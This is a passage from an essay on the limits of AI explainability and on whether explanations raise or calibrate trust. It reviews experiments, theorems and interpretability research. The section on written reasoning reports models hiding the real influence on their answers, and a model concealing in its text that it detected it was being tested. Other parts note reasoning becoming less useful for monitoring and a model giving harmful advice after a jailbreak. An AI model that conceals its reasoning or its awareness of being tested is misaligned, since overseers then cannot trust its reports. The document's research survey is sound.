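Adding more subgroups to a table of a model's test results does not always improve it. Ten yes-or-no facts about applicants define 1,024 subgroups, so a test on 10,000 people would have about 10 in each. If the model is wrong about 10% of the people in each subgroup, the chance that it makes no errors on 10 of them is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. By chance alone, hundreds of subgroups would show no errors and others would show an alarming number. Someone has to decide which groups matter, and a reader who sees only the finished table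 can't check whether a different split would have reversed the result.

Premise 2, that people can understand what they see, is a fairly safe assumption for a short table like this. It is also plausible for a statement about two inputs, such as "a high income helps only if your debts are low". It becomes doubtful at around four interacting inputs, and most useful models have more. Even the New York apartment data, with eight facts about each apartment, allow 70 combinations of four, and a neural network can use all of them at once.

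## How far a person can understand a large model

The people who struggled to interpret graphs with five variables had some idea that they were struggling, but people often don't realize that they don't understand a machine. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people tend to think they know how a zip or a can opener works until they have to explain it. They called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

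*Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes a test of how well people judge their own understanding. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood 48 things. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated themselves again, their ratings fell, typically by about half a standard deviation. The drop was larger for mechanisms than for facts such as capital cities, for film plots, or for procedures such as cooking pasta.

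Education doesn't seem to remove the illusion. Gaviria and Corredor cite a study by Fisher and Keil in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field. Access to search engines and AI may make it worse. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may believe they "know" whatever they can easily look up. The drop in ratings may partly reflect a general loss of confidence, since Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining something unrelated also exposes the illusion.

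### The illusion with a small model

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations of a model produce the same illusion. Participants played private lenders on a website where people ask for loans. A model predicted each borrower's risk of default. A spreadsheet shaded facts about the borrower red if they raised the predicted risk and blue if they lowered it, with Shapley values for the strength of each effect. Participants could call up new borrowers, or invent one and see the prediction.

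They then wrote down how the model worked and answered eight questions about what it would predict. At each stage they rated their understanding from 1 to 7:

| Stage | 107 people online | 40 people with a supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | 4.33 | (skipped) |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing down how the model works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
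| After answering the eight questions | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

On average, the online group answered 2.66 of the eight questions correctly and the supervised group 2.85, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. The explanations made the online participants feel they understood the model better, but after seeing their results, they rated their understanding lower than they had before the explanations.

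The model was tiny by current standards. It combined 100 decision trees but used only seven facts about each borrower. Five of these facts had two possible values, one had three and one had four. That gives 2⁵ × 3 × 4 = 384 combinations, so a complete list of the model's predictions would fit on about eight pages. Six of the participants thought aloud as they worked. All six noticed that the facts interacted, but they often misjudged how much. Some concluded, for example, that "self-employed in rural areas are high risk" and missed that another fact, such as gender, also mattered.

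Most participants spent only a few minutes with the explanations, and a lender who used the model daily would surely do better. Everyone who took the test had seen explanations, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations improved real understanding. It does show that people saying they understand a model is poor evidence that they do.

### A page against a billion numbers

There is also a limit that has nothing to do with psychology. An explanation written in k bits, each a zero or a one, can take at most 2ᵏ forms, so it can tell apart at most 2ᵏ models. A page of 3,000 characters, at 8 bits each, has 24,000 bits. A model with a billion parameters of 16 bits each has 16 billion:

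16,000,000,000 / 24,000 ≈ 667,000 pages

A full description of an arbitrary model of this size would need about 667,000 pages. If the explanation must fit on one page, each possible page must stand for an average of 2^15,999,976,000 different parameter settings.

One reply is that the parameters are redundant, because many settings give exactly the same model. In the 100-unit network for apartment prices, swapping two units along with their weights doesn't change the output. The units have 100! possible orders, which accounts for about 525 of the network's 16,016 bits. Doubling all the numbers that feed a unit and halving the weight on its output also leaves the model unchanged, so about 100 of the 1,001 numbers are unnecessary. Larger networks also have approximate redundancy, and engineers often store their weights in 4 bits instead of 16 with little loss of accuracy. But even if 99% of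 the bits in the billion-parameter model were redundant, the rest would fill about 6,700 pages.

A better reply is that hardly anyone needs to distinguish every model from every other. An applicant may only want to know whether the bank's model would have accepted her if she had been a man. That answer takes one bit, and a page has room for thousands like it. The counting argument rules out a page from which a reader could work out everything that any large model would do, but not short, accurate answers to particular questions. Premise 2 is most defensible for answers of this kind. However, someone has to think of the question. A buyer who never wonders about one-bedroom apartments with three bathrooms won't find the flaw in the New York price formula, and a large model has far more places where such flaws could go unnoticed.

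### How wrong a short explanation has to be

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, turns the trade-off between length and error into a theorem. Rao treats an explanation as a second, simpler model g that people can use to predict the outputs of the original model f. The complexity K of a model is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces its outputs. Then, for some constant c that doesn't depend on the models,

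if K(g) < K(f) − c, then g(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one input x

The proof is by contradiction. If g agreed with f on every input, the short program for g would also compute f, so f would have a program shorter than its shortest one.

This result is correct and close to Rudin's claim that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong", but it is weak, because "at least one input" could mean one loan applicant in a trillion. Rao also argues that no system of regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can interpret and negligible error. The theorem alone can't establish that, because most people would call one error in a trillion negligible.

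Program length is also a doubtful measure of how hard something is to understand. A network that learned chess only by playing against itself has, in principle, an exact description a few pages long, consisting of the rules of chess, the training program and the starting random numbers. Anyone with enough computing power could rebuild the network from those pages, but reading them would not help a chess player understand why the network sacrificed a bishop.

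How many errors a short explanation must contain depends on the model. Suppose that a model accepts or rejects applicants on the basis of 20 yes-or-no facts. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible applicants, and the model could in principle treat each one in a way that has nothing to do with the others. For nearly all models of this kind, an explanation that gets 90% of the decisions right needs at least this fraction of the bits in the full list:

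1 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.53

That comes to about 23 pages, for an explanation that is still wrong about a tenth of the applicants.

A bank's model can predict defaults among new applicants only if it has picked up some pattern from past ones. That pattern might consist of thousands of weak signals, each of which shifts the risk slightly. If defaults do depend on thousands of small things, a short explanation of an accurate model has to leave most of them out. Nobody knows how many real models are like this, but the rule list that matched the accuracy of COMPAS shows that some apparently complicated problems have short solutions.

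### Short answers that are hard to find

An explanation can be short and still be hard to find. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied how much work a computer must do to answer questions about a single decision. In their setting every input is a yes-or-no fact and so is the output. For a rejected loan applicant, the questions would be:

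- **Smallest change:** could changing at most k facts reverse the decision?
- **Checking a reason:** do these particular facts guarantee rejection, whatever the others are?
- **Smallest reason:** is there any set of at most k facts that guarantees rejection?
- **Counting:** with these facts fixed, how many of the possible applicants would the model accept?

| Question | Decision tree | Linear formula | Neural network |
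|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Checking a reason | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Smallest reason | Hard | Fast | Harder still |
| Counting | Fast | Hard | Hard |

"Fast" means that some method's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. "Hard" means that such a method would prove P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false, though nobody has proved it either way.

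Finding the smallest change that would turn a rejection into an acceptance is easier with a linear formula than with a neural network. In a linear formula, each fact pushes the score up or down by a fixed amount. To test whether changing k facts is enough, a computer can rank the facts by how far changing each one would push the score towards acceptance, change the top k and see whether the decision flips. In a neural network, changing one fact can alter the effect of changing another, so no ranking is reliable. The obvious alternative is to try every combination, but there are about 8 trillion ways to choose 5 facts out of 1,000.

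These results broadly support the common view that trees and linear formulas are easier to explain than networks, although for each of the simpler models at least one question is hard to answer. Barceló and colleagues also found evidence, under a more technical assumption, that deep networks are harder to explain than shallow ones. Their example compares a 36-layer network with a 6-layer one.

These results concern the worst case. If an applicant has 20 facts and can change up to three of them, a computer can try all 1,350 combinations almost immediately. The results also concern how much work a computer must do to find an explanation, not how hard it is for a reader to understand. "You would have qualified with one fewer credit card" is easy to understand however long it took to find. Barceló and colleagues don't claim to have captured what people mean by interpretability. Their results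 matter most for models with very many inputs, where a bank may have to settle for an answer that is probably, but not certainly, the smallest change.

### What feature attribution can't reveal

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for a model's output, and many people use these shares to judge what would happen if an input changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that these judgments can be no better than guessing.

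The theorem covers any method with two properties that Shapley values have. First, the inputs' shares must add up to the difference between the output being explained and the average output for some comparison group. Second, if a model just adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's share must depend only on its own effect.

The problem appears even with one input. Suppose that two models score applicants on income, and that the comparison group is four past applicants, one at each of these incomes:

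| Income | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 20 | 20 |
| $40,000 | 50 | 70 |
| $50,000 | 60 | 60 |
| $60,000 | 70 | 50 |
| Average | 50 | 50 |

If two models score applicants on income alone, and an applicant who earns $50,000 scores 60 under both, 10 above the average, then income's share of her score is +10 in both cases. Yet earning another $10,000 would raise her score by 10 under model A and lower it by 10 under model B. She therefore can't tell from the +10, although it is correct, whether a higher income would help her next application.

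Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for any behaviour near the applicant and any value of the share, provided that the models can be flexible enough. Functions made of a few straight pieces suffice, and neural networks can easily represent those. Suppose that someone looks only at the share and tries to say whether more income would help. Take the chance that they are right when it would help, and the chance that they are right when it would hurt, each for the least favourable model. Then

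chance right when it helps + chance right when it hurts ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, and always answering "it helps" gives 1 + 0. Both sums equal 1, so the share adds nothing the user can rely on.

The theorem allows for any flexible model, including strange ones that training on real data might not produce. So Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight standard datasets, training ten networks on each. Shapley values and another popular method, Integrated Gradients, were close to random guessing at predicting whether raising an input would raise the output. On simple tables of data, methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case being explained could do better. On images, every method they tried was about as good as guessing.

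People do rely on the shares in this way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials whose researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule about who could join had no effect on the survival results. A safer approach is to change the input and run the model again, many times if necessary. A bank finds a counterfactual explanation this way, without needing a theory of how to divide credit among the inputs.

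Correlated inputs also make it hard to rank inputs by how much a model relies on them. If income and rent rise and fall together, one training run may produce a model that relies mainly on income, and another an equally accurate model that relies mainly on rent. No ranking of the two inputs can be faithful to both models and stay the same across runs, so the only way to avoid the conflict is to leave them unranked. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of this. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that crediting single inputs fails even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, but that crediting groups of inputs can work.

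### Whether the type of model matters

Large models of other kinds may be no easier to explain than neural networks. MIRI, for example, doubts that people could easily understand a system of 100,000 logical rules. A Bayesian network with as many nodes might even be easier to query than the rules, since it can give a probability for any statement that one of its nodes represents, and the rules may offer no such summary.

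In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues that interpreting a model means working out what its parts correspond to in the world. He considers a textbook diagram in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make a pavement wet and therefore slippery. The labels make the diagram look clear, but the mathematics doesn't use them, and the calculations would be the same with random strings as labels. Writing "tree" beside a node doesn't establish that the node tracks trees, he says, and checking whether it does is no easier than checking the same thing for a neuron.

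A reviewer of the post agreed with the main point but thought the title too strong. The reviewer argued that a model with 5 unlabelled parameters is easier to interpret than a neural network that needs 5,000 for the same job, but that nobody could interpret either model if the numbers were a trillion and a quadrillion. A second commenter doubted that probabilistic models would usually be much smaller than networks, except where people already understand the process well or the data are too noisy to support a complicated model.

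Wentworth's argument applies best to the parts of a model that are learned. Barring data-entry mistakes, a reader has good reason to believe the label "income" in a loan formula, because someone typed applicants' incomes into that column. Rudin's readable models use only inputs like this. They are readable because they are small and their labels come from the data, and a logical system with a billion learned rules would have neither advantage.

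The philosopher Paul Humphreys defined opacity by the limits of the person trying to understand a process. He called a process essentially opaque to someone who, by nature, can't know everything relevant to whether to accept its result. By this standard, a system with a trillion rules and a model with a trillion weights are both opaque to humans, though perhaps not to a being with a much larger memory.

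### What researchers have found inside networks

Mechanistic interpretability tries to find out what the parts of a trained network do. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a method called circuit tracing, which picks out the internal features that contributed to one output and draws a graph of how they influenced each other. In one example, a language model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph included a step for Texas between Dallas and the answer, Austin, so the model wasn't just repeating a memorised phrase.

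That explains one answer, but only in part. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), researchers broke a model's weights into components and drew similar graphs. They call these explanations incomplete because nobody can calculate the model's output from a graph without going back to the model. The graphs can also systematically understate how much one part affects another. The researchers think a full explanation would be an algorithm that does essentially what the network does from start to finish.

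Drawing the graphs has also taken a lot of human work. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, point out that in all earlier circuit tracing, people had to work out what each feature meant by looking through examples that activated it. Their system automates this by grouping features that play similar roles and having a language model describe each group. It scores each description by how well a model can use it to simulate what the group does. On tasks that people had already analysed by hand, the system recovered circuits that made sense. It also found groups of features responsible for harmful advice from Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model, after a prompt had bypassed its safeguards. Automation lets researchers explain far more of a network, though readers then depend on a second model to interpret the first.

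*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, finds that these methods can scale poorly because the computation behind a complex behaviour may be spread over many parts of a model and a long stretch of text. Switching off a component to see what it does can also mislead, since other components sometimes take over its function. The review concludes that a clear gap remains between explaining a mechanism and guaranteeing that a model is safe.

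Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, is much more optimistic. Early researchers found neurons that seemed to do several unrelated jobs, such as one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts together when they run out of neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata instead blames ordinary flaws in the design of those networks and weak tools for studying them. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the field's standard image model were easy to interpret. He puts the share at 99% to 100% in a model with an improved design but the same size and training data. He also thinks researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. He calls this a working hypothesis, and the figure for the last layer comes from an image model, not a chatbot.

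If he is right, large networks come much closer to passing Lipton's test of decomposability. People would still have to work out how the parts combine, and they struggle to combine even five variables. If a model had a million neurons, each with a 20-word description, reading all the descriptions at 250 words a minute would take about 1,300 hours, or 33 working weeks. The reader would then know what each neuron responds to, but not how thousands of them combine to produce one answer.

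Another approach translates a model's internal state directly into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe the numbers inside it at a given moment, and another copy to reconstruct those numbers from the description. Training rewarded more accurate reconstructions. This pushes the text to carry information, but doesn't explicitly reward it for being true as a human reader would understand it. The two copies could in principle develop a private code that looked like English. In practice, the descriptions became more informative during training, and the researchers checked their main findings by other methods. Still, a description of what a model's internal state contains at one moment doesn't explain how the model reached its answer.

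Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand networks completely, by taking them apart and describing how the pieces interact. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team has moved over the past year towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that isn't visible in a model's text and finding its causes. This means answering particular questions about a model instead of seeking a full explanation, an approach the counting argument also supports.

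### Reading a model's written reasoning

Most people who want to know why a chatbot gave an answer will read the reasoning it wrote before answering, rather than study the circuits inside the model. That reasoning is in plain language and usually sounds sensible, but it may not reflect how the model produced the answer.

To test whether a model's written reasoning shows people why it gave an answer, researchers can add something that influences the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then became more likely to choose (A) on new questions, and they wrote reasoning that supported that choice without mentioning the pattern.

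Written reasoning is more informative when a model can't solve a problem without it, because the text must then contain some of the computation, like a person's working in long division. But newer models depend less on writing out their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without doing so, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases where its internal state indicated that it was being tested, but the model didn't mention this in its text.

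Readers can also understand every sentence of a model's reasoning and still misjudge which sentences affected the result. In 2025 Mosh Levy, Zohar Elyoseph and Yoav Goldberg asked people to identify which earlier step in a model's reasoning had influenced a later one. People did only slightly better than guessing.

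## Does showing a model's workings raise trust?

People often misjudge how well they have understood an explanation, but it might still increase their trust in the model. Premise 3 is that people who understand a model's workings feel comfortable with it and trust it. This is a claim about attitudes, so researchers can test it by showing people more or less of a model's workings and asking how much they trust it. Whether explanations lead to more accurate decisions is a separate question. Most of the experiments measure trust and few measure comfort, so there is less evidence about comfort.

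### Small experiments with mixed results

In *The effects of transparency on trust*, Cramer, Evers and colleagues (2008) studied a program that recommended art from the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam. Users rated pictures, and the program looked for others with similar properties, such as the same artist or theme. Sixty people used it to choose six works for a short talk about their taste in art. For 19 of them, each recommendation had a "why" link that listed what it shared with works they had liked. Another 19 saw a confidence score, given as a percentage, that the work would interest them, and 22 saw neither.

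| Median result | No explanation | "Why" link | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended works among the six chosen | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Trust, from 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 4.7 | 3.8 |

People with the "why" link accepted significantly more recommendations than people with no explanation. None of the differences in trust was significant, but with about 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The researchers also dropped anyone in the "why" group who never used the link, which left only people curious enough to click, and they may have differed from the others from the start.

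People who felt they understood the program tended to trust it more. But when the researchers scored 21 people's descriptions of how it worked, they found no relationship between the scores and how well those people thought they understood it.

*The Effect of Explanations on Trust in an Assistance System* (2021) reports nearly the opposite result to the art experiment. Forty people used a public transport assistant in virtual reality. Explanations raised the trust they reported on a questionnaire, but not the trust they showed in their behaviour. Scharowski and colleagues had suggested that explanations may affect what people do more than the trust they report, which fits the art experiment but not this one.

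A dispute over homework inspired a larger experiment, published in 2016. Students in a big course noticed that some teaching assistants marked more harshly than others. They calmed down when the instructor promised to correct the grades statistically, then got upset again when they saw the original and corrected grades. Kizilcec, in *How Much Information?*, recreated the situation in an online course where 103 students had their essays graded by other students. Each student saw one of three messages:

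- **Low transparency:** the grade, and a statement that it came from their peers.
- **Medium transparency:** the grade, and an explanation that an algorithm had adjusted it for the graders' bias and accuracy.
- **High transparency:** the same explanation, plus the grade each peer had given and how the algorithm had adjusted it.

Students had also graded their own essays. Kizilcec counted them as disappointed if their final grade was more than two points below the one they had given themselves. The table shows their average trust on a scale from 0 to 6:

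| Transparency | Disappointed students | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Medium | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| High | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Across all the students, transparency had no significant effect on trust. It did affect the disappointed students, who trusted the system most after the medium message. Kizilcec argues that people can accept a bad result if they think the procedure was fair, but that the individual grades drew their attention back to the result or confused them.

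Kizilcec concluded that designers should aim for "not too little and not too much" transparency, but six groups averaging 17 students are weak evidence for that. The medium message closed the gap in trust between disappointed and other students partly because the other students trusted the system less than they did with the low message. The trust score also included a question about how well students understood the grading, so it didn't measure trust alone.

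Few students can have understood the medium message's mention of an "expectation maximization algorithm with a prior for class grades", but they could understand its assurance that the system corrected for harsh graders. This suggests that the assurance accounted for most of the message's effect on trust.

An explanation might raise trust even if it has no content, such as a bank's "we declined your application because our model assessed it". In the 1970s the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues found that people at a photocopier let someone who said "because I have to make copies" go ahead of them about as often as someone who gave a real reason, as long as the favour was small. In 2019 Malin Eiband and colleagues tested a similar idea with a program that recommended food, giving thirty people real explanations, empty ones or none.

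Eiband and colleagues found that explanations containing no real information produced about as much trust as real ones. The study had only 30 people in three groups, too few to show that the two are equally effective. Still, the result means that a rise in trust after an explanation is poor evidence that anyone understood it.

### The average effect

Combining many studies should help with the problem of small samples. The 2025 meta-analysis by Atf and Lewis, *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, covers 90 studies and finds an average correlation of about 0.19 between explainability and trust. The square of a correlation gives the share of variance that one thing accounts for in another:

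0.196² ≈ 0.038

So differences in explainability account for less than 4% of the variance in trust.

The effect is larger than this suggests. In an experiment that gave explanations to half of the participants, a correlation of 0.196 would mean that average trust was about 0.4 standard deviations higher in that half. If trust followed a bell curve in each half, a random person with an explanation would trust the system more than a random person without one about 61% of the time. That gain is worthwhile if explanations are easy to provide, though an explanation would not guarantee higher trust.

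The results also vary a lot between studies. Atf and Lewis estimate that 78% of this variation reflects real differences between the studies, with chance accounting for the rest. They put the variance of the true correlations at 0.009, which is a standard deviation of about 0.095. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie within

0.196 ± 1.96 × 0.095

or between about 0.01 and 0.38. A company that adds explanations to its product could therefore see almost no effect on trust, or one twice as large as the average.

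Even these figures are rough. Atf and Lewis call the correlation "moderate" in their abstract but weak in the text, where they use a scale on which moderate correlations start at 0.3. They also say that they excluded qualitative studies that reported no statistics, yet they describe 30 of the 90 studies as measuring trust with qualitative methods such as interviews. Another 17 studies are described as focusing on data governance and ethics, and it isn't clear how these would yield a correlation between explainability and trust. The second decimal place of the estimate therefore means little, but the meta-analysis is reasonable evidence that the average effect is positive and fairly small.

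### When understanding raises trust and when it lowers it

Two newer experiments both found a link between understanding and trust, but in opposite directions.

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven charts that explained a model. One used Shapley values to explain a patient's predicted risk of death, and another was a heatmap of a possible fault on a circuit board. Everyone saw each chart twice, once by itself and once with a text by GPT-5.6 Sol on how to read it. Each time, they rated from 1 to 5 how well they understood the model and how much they trusted its prediction.

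| Average rating | Chart alone | Chart and text |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 3.61 | 3.96 |
| Trust | 3.76 | 4.01 |

Truss and colleagues then estimated how much of the gain in trust came through the gain in felt understanding. The text raised felt understanding by 0.351 points, and each extra point of felt understanding went with 0.682 extra points of trust:

0.351 × 0.682 ≈ 0.239

The total gain in trust was 0.255 points, so the feeling of understanding could account for nearly all of it. But each person rated both their trust and their understanding, and the text might have put some people in a generous mood that raised both ratings. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation can't rule this out.

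They also didn't test whether anyone understood the models better. They accept that the text may have created an illusion of understanding, like the one Chromik and colleagues found with a small loan model. The text may also have raised trust by describing the charts' benefits. The researchers had instructed GPT-5.6 Sol to end with how the chart helps users and to include any relevant improvements in accuracy. For the circuit board, it wrote that heatmaps had helped inspectors catch 93% of defects instead of 82%. A reader could sensibly trust the model more after learning this, without understanding the heatmap any better.

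Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, used a biased model that recommended loans for 24% of the men in a test set and 1.4% of the women. The researchers showed 438 people seven of its decisions, using one of six kinds of chart, and tested how well they understood them. People who understood the model better trusted it less (correlation −0.28), apparently because they were more likely to notice the bias. Once the researchers allowed for how biased people thought the model was, understanding had no significant effect on trust.

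That correlation could have other causes, so Kaufman and colleagues ran three experiments in which they changed the chart or the model. The table gives the effects in standard deviations:

| Change | Understanding | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding explicit figures to a chart | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Using a fairer model | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Using a busier chart instead of a simpler one | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

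People trusted the fairer model more, although it was slightly less accurate (79% compared with 81%). This is encouraging for anyone who wants trust to depend on how a model behaves. But the busier chart also raised trust, which is worrying because the model was exactly as biased as before. A bank that cared only about its customers' trust could try several charts and publish the one that made the bias hardest to notice.

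People's own interests mattered more than any of these changes. They trusted the model about 1.26 standard deviations more when they thought it would lend to them, or when they agreed that it would be right to refuse them. The disappointed students in Kizilcec's study similarly trusted the grading less when they had little information about it.

Bias against women is also an unusually easy flaw to suspect. Some participants thought that even the fairer model discriminated, just because its inputs included sex and age. People might understand a chart equally well but overlook a less familiar problem, such as the missing bedrooms in the New York price formula, and so have no reason to trust the model less.

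### Admitting weaknesses and admitting the use of AI

A developer can tell people about a model's flaw instead of leaving them to find it. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 people in the UK to judge 15 predictions by a model that looks for skin cancer in photographs. One group first learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the model's prediction, even though the skin was the same. Other groups saw examples of predictions without this warning, or no examples.

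The warning had no significant effect on a 30-question measure of trust in the system once the researchers controlled for people's general inclination to trust AI and a few other differences between them. It did affect ratings of individual predictions, though not consistently. Whether the examples showed high-confidence or low-confidence predictions also made no difference.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the predictions people happened to see mattered more than the introduction. Participants saw one of five sets of predictions, and the set explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between their trust in individual predictions and the model's actual performance. The introduction explained about 3%. Part of this difference arises because the model did better on some sets than on others, so the gap would vary between sets even if everyone gave the same ratings. For the ratings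 themselves, the set explained about 6% of the variation and the introduction about 5%.

A bank can also be transparent by saying that it uses a model, without showing how the model works. In 2025 Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann reported 13 experiments on how disclosing the use of AI at work affects trust in people and organisations, including professors, analysts and an investment fund. Those who disclosed it were trusted less than those who said nothing, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Schilke and Reimann think that using AI made the work seem less legitimate.

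Trust fell further when someone else exposed the use of AI, so hiding it is risky. These experiments measured trust in the person who used the AI, not in the AI itself. They are still evidence against the idea that openness is generally reassuring, because others trusted people less when they disclosed their use of AI.

### Why the results differ

Most of these results make sense if openness changes trust according to what people learn, compared with what they would otherwise have assumed. Probability theory gives a reason to expect this. Suppose an applicant is 60% confident that a bank's model treats women fairly. She expects an honest explanation to look reassuring 90% of the time if the model is fair, and 30% of the time if it isn't. Then

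chance of a reassuring explanation = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66

confidence after a reassuring explanation = 0.54 / 0.66 ≈ 82%

confidence after a worrying explanation = 0.06 / 0.34 ≈ 18%

Weighted by how likely each outcome is, her confidence after reading the explanation averages

0.66 × (0.54 / 0.66) + 0.34 × (0.06 / 0.34) = 0.54 + 0.06 = 0.60

which is where she started. The same holds for any other numbers, provided that she updates her beliefs consistently. She can expect an explanation to change her mind, but she can't expect it to change her mind in the model's favour.

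If explanations raise trust on average, there must be some other reason. People may start out too suspicious, in which case the truth will usually be better than they expect. Researchers may mostly explain models that work well. People may also respond to the mere presence of a reason, as they seem to have done with Eiband's empty explanations. Trust also includes willingness to depend on a model, and a cautious person might be more willing once she knows its weaknesses, even if her overall opinion of it is no higher.

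This account fits the grading experiment quite well. The disappointed students had a reason to suspect unfair grading, and they learned from the medium message that the system corrected for it. The other students were less suspicious to begin with. The texts in Truss and colleagues' experiment contained mostly good news about the models, while the clearer charts in the loan experiments showed bad news. The disclosures that Schilke and Reimann studied were presumably also bad news for anyone who had assumed that a person did all the work.

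Average trust in the art program hardly changed, possibly because explanations raised trust among people whom the program served well and lowered it among the rest. Cramer, Wielinga and colleagues (2008) report in *The effects of transparency on perceived and actual competence* that people's opinion of the program was related to how well it actually performed only if they could see the reasons for its recommendations.

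The fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is easy to label an explanation good or bad news after seeing its effect on trust. The best evidence is the experiment with the fairer loan model, where the researchers changed what people could learn from the chart but kept its style the same. The skin cancer experiment fits less well, since a warning about a serious weakness had little effect on people's general trust. The busier loan chart shows that presentation matters as well as content.

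In a passage that Atf and Lewis quote, Rudin and her co-authors say that readable models "could also engender distrust" and simply let users decide whether to trust them. Premise 3 leaves out the possibility of distrust. The premise is most plausible for models that turn out to be better than people feared. A bank with a biased model could lose its customers' trust if they understood the explanation, so it would have good reason to prefer that they didn't.

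## Do explanations help people rely on the right answers?

An explanation that raises trust helps its reader only if the reader places that trust in the right answers. Premise 4 is that readers do. If an explanation makes a loan officer follow a model's advice more often whether the advice is right or wrong, it hasn't calibrated her trust, even if she likes the explanation.

An experiment can test whether explanations help people rely on the right answers only if some of the AI's advice is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports an improvement in accuracy, but it used only cases in which the advice was correct, so anyone who followed the advice blindly would have got every case right.

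### Apartment prices again

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues built their short price formula for a test of this kind. In their first experiment, 1,250 people recruited online estimated what apartments had sold for. Some had the two-input formula and others had an eight-input version. Half of each group could see the formula, and half saw only its predictions. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, and the two versions gave the same rounded price for every ordinary one, so only the presentation differed. A fifth group had no model.

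After ten practice apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict for each of twelve more, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves.

People who could see the two-input formula were clearly better at guessing its predictions, so they understood it in Lipton's sense of simulatability. They reported slightly more confidence in it than people who had the hidden eight-input version, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they followed it no more closely.

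People would have done better to follow the model more. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists average errors from this research of $331,000 for people alone, $232,000 for people with a model and $200,000 for the model alone. Having a model closed about three quarters of the gap between people's average error and the model's, and copying its predictions would have closed the rest.

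The last two apartments had odd layouts. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. People who could see the formula, including the bathroom figure, stayed closer to the model's price than people who couldn't.

The researchers then ran three more experiments to find out why:

| Experiment | People | What changed | Did seeing the formula make people worse at correcting the odd apartment's price? |
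|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | (the original) | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten, to match typical US homes | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they heard of the model | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a warning about the unusual layout | Yes without the warning, no clear difference with it |

The researchers' preferred explanation for the harm is that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. In the first two experiments, price estimates were worst when people saw the eight-input formula, which put the most information on the screen. Another possible cause is anchoring, the pull of a number that people have already seen. In those experiments, people guessed the model's price before making their own estimate, and their guess stayed on the screen. People who could see the formula correctly guessed that the price would be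 high, while those who couldn't seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, so they guessed lower. But the fourth experiment left out the guessing step, and the harm still came back when people got no warning.

This finding is about people who are busy with another task. Someone looking for faults in a model can gain a great deal from seeing its workings, even if a buyer pricing twelve apartments does not. The researchers designed the odd apartments by reading the formula and noticing that it overvalued bathrooms. They suggest flagging unusual cases and hiding the workings until the user asks for them.

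### When people and the model are equally good

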